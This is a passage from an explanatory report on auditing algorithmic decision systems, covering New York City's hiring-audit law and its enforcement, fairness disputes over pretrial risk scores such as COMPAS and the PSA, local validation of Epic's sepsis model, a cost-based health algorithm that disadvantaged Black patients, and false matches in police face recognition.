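| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| No date of first use, which the law requires | 86% of audits |
| No job or position named | 62% of audits |
| An impact ratio above 1, which the rule's definition makes impossible | 54% of audits |
| Test data used instead of records of real applicants | 16% of reports |

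Missing data on race or sex matters most. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each group's ratio would fall if everyone whose race or sex was unknown belonged to that group and the tool had rejected them all. In that extreme case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the people with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.8.

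The test data were sometimes useless. One auditor gave made-up applicants random scores, which can't be used to measure how a tool treats real applicants. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some results, probably because the auditor had pooled several companies' data. A JetBlue applicant can't learn from such a report how JetBlue's own applicants fared.

The published audits probably also look better than the unpublished ones. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) describes interviews by two research organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society, with fewer than 20 auditors and other experts on the law. According to Wright and colleagues, several of these auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. People who sell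 audits have a reason to describe the problem as widespread, and nobody has checked their estimate. But Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer when they asked why, and it may simply have stopped using the tool.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Mayuga (2025), its commissioner at the time, told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to enforce the law. She described an "education-first approach" and said there had been few complaints.

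Six months later, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the enforcement "ineffective" after examining the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

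The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The city has not confirmed these potential violations, and one company may account for several. But the review probably missed more serious problems, because all 32 companies had published something. Their names came from work by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, which conducted the two searches. An employer that had used a tool for two years without an audit would not have been on the list.

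The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, agreeing to route complaints properly, check that employers repeat their audits every year and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violators that nobody has complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, and the law firm DLA Piper advises employers, so both firms gain if employers expect tougher enforcement.

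The department has changed since then. New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, appointed Sam Levine, the former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. A new city law, *Local Law 25 of 2026*, requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

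Levine's early priorities also include pricing, subscriptions and customer service, so the new staff will have to divide their time between those areas and hiring tools. An investigation of employers that have published nothing would be a good sign, since the department's earlier review could not cover them.

### Why so few audits appeared

Letting employers decide whether the law covers them did the most damage, because it makes the other failures hard to detect. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that turns an applicant's data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says about how it uses the result. They acknowledge that this could remove one benefit of the current definition, which may encourage some employers to rely less on their software to avoid an audit.

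Vendors hold much of the data auditors need. An early version of the law would have made vendors responsible for the audits, but after lobbying by large employers and vendors, the final version gave that duty to employers. An employer that rents its software may not be able to give an auditor the training data or records of how the tool works. Groves reports that auditors routinely call access to data their greatest obstacle. Moving the duty to vendors would help, though a city has little power over a developer based elsewhere.

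Relying on complaints made it easy for employers to avoid detection. An applicant who gets no notice may not know that software was involved, and so may not complain. The department therefore shouldn't have treated a lack of complaints as a sign that employers were complying, especially when most test calls were misrouted. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could do so and rarely did.

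An employer with a bad audit result also has a legal reason to hide it. The city sets no pass mark, but a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a low impact ratio as evidence of discrimination. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients to risk the city's fine instead. The maximum fine, about $550,000 a year, exceeds the $365,000 that the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay in 2023 to settle a federal case over software that rejected older applicants. But if an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of paying the maximum, the expected cost is only about $5,500 a year.

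Adding a pass mark, as Wright and colleagues propose, would give the audits more force but also give employers with failing tools another reason not to publish them. The city could offer a safe harbour, a promise that nobody may use a published audit against the employer while it fixes the tool. That would encourage publication, but it would keep applicants who had already lost jobs because of the tool from using evidence they need.

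A public register, which both research teams recommend, would have fewer drawbacks. It would work best if every large employer had to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no tool covered by the law. Filing neither would then be a violation in itself, and the department could check a sample of the statements.

### What the law achieved

Before 2023 there were no legally required audits of commercial hiring software to learn from. Auditors now have a standard calculation. Gerchick and colleagues have also published the results of all 116 audits as an open dataset, which researchers can use to find faults that a single report would not reveal, such as identical results at several companies. One of Groves's interviewees, who helps companies prepare for audits, called the law "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better.

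Auditors also told the interviewers that the law led some companies to adopt wider safeguards for AI. Wright and colleagues think its most useful effect may be to make employers measure what their software does and ask whether they need it. One company told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That reduces the risk of biased software, but applicants are better off only if the people replacing it are fairer. Employers don't have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

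These are reasonable defences of a first attempt, but they don't show that the law reduced discrimination. Wright and colleagues say it is impossible to tell from the published audits whether it did. Groves concludes that the law failed to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer.

### Lawsuits as a source of evidence

Rejected applicants can also seek evidence through the courts. Local Law 144 does not limit their right to sue. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers that used its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He alleges its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers, not its software, decide whom to hire.

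In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the case against Workday continue on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. After the two sides exchange evidence, a defendant in such a case can ask the judge to decertify the collective, which would split it into individual claims. The judge then looks more closely at whether the applicants' situations are alike, which could be hard to show if hundreds of employers used different settings.

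*Mobley v. Workday* could produce evidence that the city's audits don't. The applicant's lawyers can demand internal tests, records from many customers and testimony under oath, while an auditor hired by one employer may get only what the vendor chooses to provide. The case also covers age and disability, which the city's required calculation omits.

But lawsuits are slow, and the software may have changed by the time a court reaches a verdict. Courts often let companies keep commercial records confidential, and a settlement can end a case before anyone outside it sees the evidence.

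*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes *Mobley* as a test of whether vendors can face discrimination claims under state law as well. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether an applicant's score counts as a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that lets people see and dispute their credit records. If it does, applicants could find out what a tool had recorded about them and correct mistakes without proving discrimination.

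## Auditing risk scores used by courts

Courts can check some of their software's mistakes more easily than employers can, because court and jail records show which released defendants missed a hearing or were arrested again. An auditor can use those records to count a risk score's errors, at least for released defendants.

### From criminal record to risk score

Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports that the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions. Its nine items come from existing records, so it doesn't require an interview with the defendant. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a study of Multnomah County, Oregon, lists the points for each item. The table applies the scale for new arrests to an invented 21-year-old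 who already has a charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one recent missed hearing.

| Item | Possible points | This defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 3 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier violent convictions | Up to 2 | 0 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | Up to 2 | 1 |
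| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 7 |

Seven points put the defendant in group 5 of 6. A similar scale covers missed hearings, and a yes-or-no flag covers violence.

An auditor has to find out what a court does with the score, because that determines how much harm a mistake can do. Multnomah County, Oregon, combines the two scales to recommend a level of monitoring for people who are released, from none at all to a weekly phone call and perhaps a monthly visit. Judges there don't use the score to decide whom to detain, so a score that is too high could mean a few unnecessary phone calls. In Broward County, Florida, officials used a different score, COMPAS, mainly to decide whether to release or detain people before trial, so a score that was too high could lead to months in jail.

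### Accuracy and the choice of cut-off

Lovins and Magnuson followed people booked into the Multnomah County jail between June 2023 and December 2025, until their cases closed. The new-arrest scale covered 7,029 of them.

| Group | People | Share with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,246 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 1,646 | 15.7% |
| 3 | 1,282 | 19.1% |
| 4 | 1,142 | 25.9% |
| 5 | 422 | 30.1% |
| 6 | 291 | 32.4% |

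The auditor first checks discrimination, which in statistics means how well a score separates people who have the outcome from people who don't. The AUC here was 0.658, far below the 0.91 of the ADNEX tumour model.

The next check is calibration. The PSA places defendants in risk groups rather than giving each a probability, so the auditor checks that arrest rates rise from each group to the next, and that within each group they are the same for men and women, or for Black and white defendants. If a tool gives percentages, the auditor can compare them directly with the actual rates. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* that the OxRec tool systematically underestimated reoffending until they updated it.

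Even if people with higher risk scores are arrested more often, a court can misclassify many people when it applies a cut-off. If Multnomah County treated groups 5 and 6 as high-risk, it would flag 713 people, of whom about 221 had a new arrest. It would be wrong about 69% of the people it flagged and miss 81% of those who had a new arrest. Adding group 4 would reduce the share it missed to 57%, but it would flag 1,855 people and be wrong about 72% of them.

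The choice of cut-off depends on how bad each mistake is. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. A ratio of 2.6 implies a cut-off of about 28%, which in Multnomah County would flag groups 5 and 6. A ratio of 15 implies a cut-off of about 6%, which would flag everyone.

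### The dispute over COMPAS

In the best-known audit of a court score, *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported for ProPublica that Northpointe's COMPAS score was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to later criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400, about 4% of the matches were wrong.

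COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica counted 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as a prediction of recidivism, meaning reoffending. It counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. Its main comparison looked like this:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
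| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate (share with a new arrest) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share of people with a new arrest whom the score missed) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated white defendants as low risk far more often than Black defendants.

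Northpointe replied that the score was fair because flagged Black and white defendants were rearrested at similar rates. In ProPublica's own table, the rates were 63% for flagged Black defendants and 59% for flagged white defendants. Academic critics added that COMPAS was well calibrated for both groups.

Some critics also thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low. But when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be wrongly flagged. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had used different samples for different analyses. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* says one of its methods accounts for time, so that analysis could include people with less than two years of records.

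Criminal history explains part of the gap in false positives. Chouldechova found that, among people with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged as high risk were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe were measuring different things, and simple arithmetic links them. Let *p* be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of *N* people, *pN* have a new arrest, and the score correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without a new arrest gives Chouldechova's identity:

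FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If a risk score has the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) in two groups with different base rates of reoffending, its false positive rates have to differ. Suppose the PPV is 60% and the FNR is 40% in both groups. If 50% of people in one group reoffend and 20% in the other, the false positive rates are 40% and 10%.

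| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New arrests | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People without a new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but a person who would stay out of trouble is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in the other group. Group A has more correct flags, so at the same reliability it also has more wrong ones, and these fall on a smaller number of people who stay out of trouble.

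Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups.

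A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The reason takes only a few lines. Let *x* be the average score of people with the outcome and *y* the average score of people without it. If a score is calibrated, its average in a group equals that group's base rate, so

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*.

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, this equation has to hold for two values of *p*, which is possible only when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, meaning perfect prediction. When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but doesn't always. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Their result doesn't depend on how the score is produced, so it also applies to a judge's own estimates of risk.

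### Which measure suits which decision

Judges need risk scores to be calibrated, so that the same score means the same risk for every defendant. COMPAS was less well calibrated by sex than by race. ProPublica found that 61% of men rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. A judge who read the rating the same way for both sexes would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

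False positive rates matter most when a high score brings a penalty, because they show how often people who would not have been arrested again receive it. If each high score added 30 days in jail, ProPublica's rates would mean that Black defendants with no new arrest served 13.5 extra days on average, and white defendants with no new arrest served seven. Chouldechova shows that the difference between these averages always equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates.

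When a high score leads to help, such as drug treatment or a reminder about a hearing, false negatives matter more than false positives. A false positive may result in an unnecessary text message, but a person who needed a reminder and didn't get one may forget the hearing and end up in jail.

A county could make error rates more equal, but doing so has drawbacks. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, while keeping predictive values equal, would raise their false negative rate from 28% to about 70%. She thinks it may be better to let predictive values differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. In the invented example, the county could lower group A's false positive rate to 17% without missing more people only if 78% of its flags in that group were correct. It would need a better score to achieve this, because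 changing the cut-off alone would not be enough. Separate cut-offs by race would also be open to constitutional challenge in the United States.

An auditor should therefore report predictive values, calibration and both error rates for each group. The people responsible for the court's policy then have to decide which differences they can justify.

### Arrests are not offences

All these figures use arrests as a proxy for offences. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes reported for 2015, so some of the people whom ProPublica counted as wrongly flagged may have reoffended.

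The problem is worse when the police catch one group more often than another. Suppose 40% of each group reoffends, but the police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half of those in the other. The recorded reoffending rates are then 30% and 20%. A score that predicts arrests accurately will be higher for the more heavily policed group for the same behaviour, and it will appear well calibrated in an audit based on arrests.

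An auditor can repeat the analysis using only violent offences, since the police solve a larger share of them, or using convictions instead of arrests. Neither approach removes the problem. Arrests for violent offences are also rare, so the results are less precise, and convictions depend on what prosecutors and judges do.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The missing outcomes of detained defendants can leave a score's accuracy very uncertain. Suppose 100 people get a high score and a judge detains the 60 who seem most dangerous. If ten of the 40 released are arrested again, the observed rate is 25%. If the judge had released all 100, the rate could have been anywhere from 10% to 70%.

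Severson and colleagues tested the PSA in New Mexico and say they excluded people who stayed in custody throughout their cases. Their results therefore describe only people whom judges were willing to release. But their summary table lists just 83% of the final sample as released before trial, which is hard to reconcile with that exclusion. If some detained people remained in the data and counted as successes, high scores would look less accurate than they are.

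Some courts assign cases to judges at random. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would detain, so an auditor can use their outcomes to estimate what would happen if similar defendants were released. But if every judge detains the defendants who seem most dangerous, the auditor can't observe what those defendants would do if released.

Supervision can also make a score appear to overestimate risk, for example if weekly phone calls prevent bad outcomes among high-scoring people. Severson and colleagues adjusted for the level of supervision, and higher scores still predicted worse outcomes.

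### The COMPAS data as a benchmark

ProPublica published its data, which researchers have since used to test methods for making algorithms fairer. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a serious mistake in the data. ProPublica collected arrests only until the end of March 2016, so it couldn't follow people scored in late 2014 for two full years. It kept the people in this group who had been rearrested but left out the rest. This inflated the two-year rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%.

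The mistake barely affects ProPublica's main finding, because the false positive rate uses only people without a new arrest. It matters more for Northpointe's defence. If COMPAS flagged the surplus people as often as it flagged others with a new arrest, removing them would lower the positive predictive value for all defendants, the share of flagged people who had a new arrest, from 61% to about 52%.

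*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) argues that risk-assessment datasets contain too many measurement errors and biases to serve as generic fairness benchmarks, and that researchers who use them often ignore how courts work. A method that equalises error rates on the Broward data does so for predictions of recorded arrests in one county a decade ago. This result helps check that the method's code works, but it is weak evidence that the method would make a court fairer.

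### Comparing the score with people

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) used the same data to compare COMPAS with human judgement. People recruited online read short descriptions of 1,000 Broward defendants, including their age, sex, charge and criminal record, and predicted whether they would reoffend. The majority answer from each group of 20 people was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula using only age and the number of earlier convictions did about as well as COMPAS. For comparison, predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right about 55% of the time in ProPublica's full two-year data.

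Equivant, formerly Northpointe, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the study wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. Most of those inputs concern a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. The company also criticised the study for lacking an independent validation sample. The correction about inputs is fair, but it doesn't change the accuracy figures. If COMPAS uses only a few facts about a defendant, it is less surprising that a formula using two can match it.

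In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) raised a more damaging problem with Dressel and Farid's study, which had told participants after each case whether they were right. Lin and colleagues reproduced the result under those conditions, but algorithms generally did better than people when participants got no such feedback or had more information to weigh. Judges usually work under those harder conditions.

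Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* that critics found Dressel and Farid's study "largely invalid". They cite a meta-analysis of 31 studies in which tools were generally more accurate than unstructured human judgement, and argue that an imperfect tool is often better than none. Dressel and Farid's study is poor evidence that judges can match a score. But the success of its two-factor formula gives courts good reason to ask why they should buy a secret score if a public checklist works as well.

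### When judges override the score

Judges usually see an algorithm's recommendation and can reject it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared the results of each judge's bail decisions with an estimate of what would have happened if the judge had followed the algorithm. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

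The result doesn't justify forbidding overrides, since some judges evidently know something useful that the algorithm doesn't take into account. It also depends on estimates for people whom judges detained. A randomised trial of the PSA provides contrary evidence. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that seeing the PSA's recommendations did not make a judge's cash-bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse.

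An auditor can't assume either result applies to another court. That court should record each recommendation, the judge's decision and the reason for any override. The auditor can then check whether overrides favour one group, and whether people released against the algorithm's recommendation do better than it predicted.

### Recent validations and outside audits

Multnomah County's current validation study found that the PSA's violence flag was almost useless. Of the 485 people with the flag, 10.1% had a new arrest for violence, compared with 5.8% of the 6,592 without it. Only about 49 of the roughly 431 people with such an arrest had been flagged. The county had already decided not to show the flag to judges, and the study supports that decision. The PSA's other scales worked less well for people charged with felonies, with AUCs of about 0.59.

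Lovins and Magnuson conclude from similar AUCs that the PSA performs comparably across racial groups. For new arrests, the AUC was 0.646 for white people, 0.627 for Black people and 0.677 for Hispanic people. They don't report false positive or false negative rates, and similar AUCs can't rule out the disparity in those rates that ProPublica found for COMPAS. ProPublica's measure of ranking accuracy was also almost identical for Black and white defendants. In Multnomah County, 22% of Black people and 30% of white people were in the lowest-risk group for new arrests, so an auditor should check who gets unnecessary monitoring.

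The study also appears to contain a copying error. It puts 2,246 people in the lowest-risk group for missed hearings, the same number as for new arrests, but its separate figures for men and women add up to 2,737. The county should check the tables against the original data.

The numbers are also more informative than the words that describe them, because studies label similar values differently. Lovins and Magnuson call the AUC of 0.633 for missed hearings "acceptable". Severson and colleagues use a scale on which values from 0.56 to 0.63 are poor.

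In New Mexico, the PSA did somewhat better, with AUCs of 0.713 for missed hearings and 0.678 for new arrests. But the auditors could use only 10,872 of 53,268 cases, mostly because the jail records, some of them handwritten, were unreliable. Race or ethnicity was missing for 65% of the people in the final sample, so the auditors could not compare the score's accuracy by race. They still recommended that courts keep using it.

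Eticas Foundation's *Automating (In)Justice* is an outside audit of RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia, Spain, use to assess inmates. The auditors had to rely on interviews and public data on prisoners and reoffending. They concluded that the tool was neither reliable nor fair enough. An auditor would need individual scores and outcomes to calculate error rates.

Elsewhere in Spain, prisons use the TVR score to help decide on temporary releases. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025) reports that only 62 of the nearly 1,500 prisoners in the sample used to design it were women. The TVR's predictions of who would abscond were right between 53% and 70% of the time, depending on the risk level. One expert, Clemente, told Civio that he knew of no plan to evaluate or update it.

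A score also can't help if staff don't calculate it. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022 had no valid RisCanvi assessment at the time, because staff had never assessed them or had last done so more than six months earlier. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025, but a more accurate algorithm would not make up for missing or outdated assessments.

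## Checking accuracy where the system will be used

The Multnomah County study took a risk score developed elsewhere and tested it on the county's own defendants. This is external validation, which means testing a system on people and places that were not used to develop it. Hospitals and police forces need it too, because a system can match its developer's reported results in one place but not in another.

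### How to run a local validation

Suppose a hospital is considering software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The hospital could validate the software in six steps.

1. **Define the population.** The hospital might include every adult who comes to its emergency department or wards over six months. It should count the patients whom the software cannot score, because they can get sepsis too.
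2. **Run the software silently.** The software calculates scores, but staff don't see them. Otherwise an alert might lead a doctor to treat a patient early enough to prevent sepsis, and a correct warning would look like a false alarm.
3. **Fix the threshold in advance.** The hospital can choose the score that triggers an alert using old records, then test it on new patients. An analyst who tries 100 thresholds on the same patients and reports the best will make the software look better than it is.
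4. **Obtain outcomes independently.** Doctors who can't see the scores review the records and decide who had sepsis and when it began.
5. **Check calibration and subgroups.** The hospital compares predicted with actual risk, and error rates at the chosen threshold for each group of patients.
6. **Count the alerts.** The hospital works out how many alerts each nurse would get in a shift, how many would be right, and how many would come before staff had already suspected sepsis.

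### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63.

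The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At the threshold they used, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics, the group an alert is most likely to help.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed 67% of cases and would then have missed more. The threshold doesn't affect the AUC, so it can't explain why the AUC was low. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, since a model adjusted to local patients might have done better.

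According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the first version of the sepsis model had AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in external validations at other hospitals.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it this way.

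| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. The old version's AUCs at those sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found. But more than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, so a hospital needs to check which version it has.

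The threshold row shows why a hospital can't copy another hospital's threshold. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and perhaps far fewer. Wong and colleagues chose each threshold using the same patients on whom they measured the results. That is reasonable for comparing hospitals, but a hospital that fixes its threshold beforehand may not catch exactly 60% of its cases.

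Although MetroHealth had the highest AUC, a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than one in Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon.

Even the better version would give staff a lot of extra work. At Michigan, the 60% threshold would flag about 50 patients a day, of whom about seven would have sepsis. The model also recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Across the four systems, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

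The 60% is less impressive in light of the table's bottom row. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to about 42%. Staff may have recognised many of these patients without the model, but a hospital that expects a warning for most sepsis patients should know about the gap.

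The test also fell short of steps two and four. The hospitals were already using the new version to alert staff, because they could not do without a warning system while they tested it. A patient counted as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert could prompt them to do both, which would make the model look more accurate. It is somewhat reassuring that sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched versions. But the test did not record a miss if the model and the doctors both overlooked a patient with sepsis.

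Wong and colleagues found no sign that the model worked unusually badly for any age, sex, race or ethnic group. They compared AUCs and typical scores but not the share of each group's sepsis cases that would trigger an alert, which a hospital should also check.

### When the tool predicts the wrong thing

A tool can pass all these checks and still do harm if its developer chose the wrong outcome to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found such a case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American hospitals and insurers were using a commercial score to choose patients for a programme that gives extra help to people with complex illnesses. The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

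The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a hospital that checked its predictions against costs would have found little wrong. But the hospital wanted to find the sickest patients, and costs understated how sick Black patients were because they got less care for the same illnesses. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients.

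The researchers found the problem by comparing patients who had the same score. Among those whose scores were just high enough for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same help. The method requires only a second measure of health that doesn't depend on spending. A count of diagnoses is an imperfect measure, though, because people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

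The researchers trained one model to predict costs and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group under the first model and 27% under the second. The researchers then worked with the developer on a score that combined health and cost. In a national set of about 3.7 million patients, this score cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

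An auditor can start by asking what the hospital would do with a perfect prediction. Even if the system had predicted cost perfectly, the hospital would have sent the wrong patients to the programme.

### How face recognition produces false matches

Police face recognition also needs local testing. The best algorithms now make very few mistakes in the laboratory, but the number of false matches depends heavily on how the police use the software.

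In a one-to-one comparison, the software checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a passport gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport. In a one-to-many search, it compares a photograph of an unknown person, called the probe, with every picture in a database, called the gallery. Police use one-to-many searches to identify suspects.

The software gives each comparison a similarity score. The police can ask for every candidate above a threshold or for a fixed number of the most similar faces. A search for a fixed number always returns somebody, even if the person in the probe isn't in the gallery. The software can return nobody if the police set a threshold, but a threshold high enough to prevent false matches will also miss some true ones. Each developer has its own scale, and a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the two people are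 the same.

A larger gallery gives the software more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly matches two strangers with probability *f*, and the gallery contains *N* strangers, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*,

which is roughly *Nf* when that number is small. The table shows the result when *f* is one in a million.

| People in the gallery | Chance of at least one false match |
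|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | Almost 100% |

An error rate that would hardly matter at a passport gate would make a national police search useless, so the police need a much stricter threshold. The formula assumes that the software makes each comparison separately. Some algorithms search in other ways and keep the false match rate steady as the gallery grows, so a tester has to measure that rate directly.

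Differences between groups grow in the same way. In an example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a gallery contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software wrongly matches two different women once in 100,000 comparisons and two different men once in ten million. About 18% of searches for a woman who isn't in the gallery then produce a false match, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though the gallery contains fewer women.

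### What NIST's tests show

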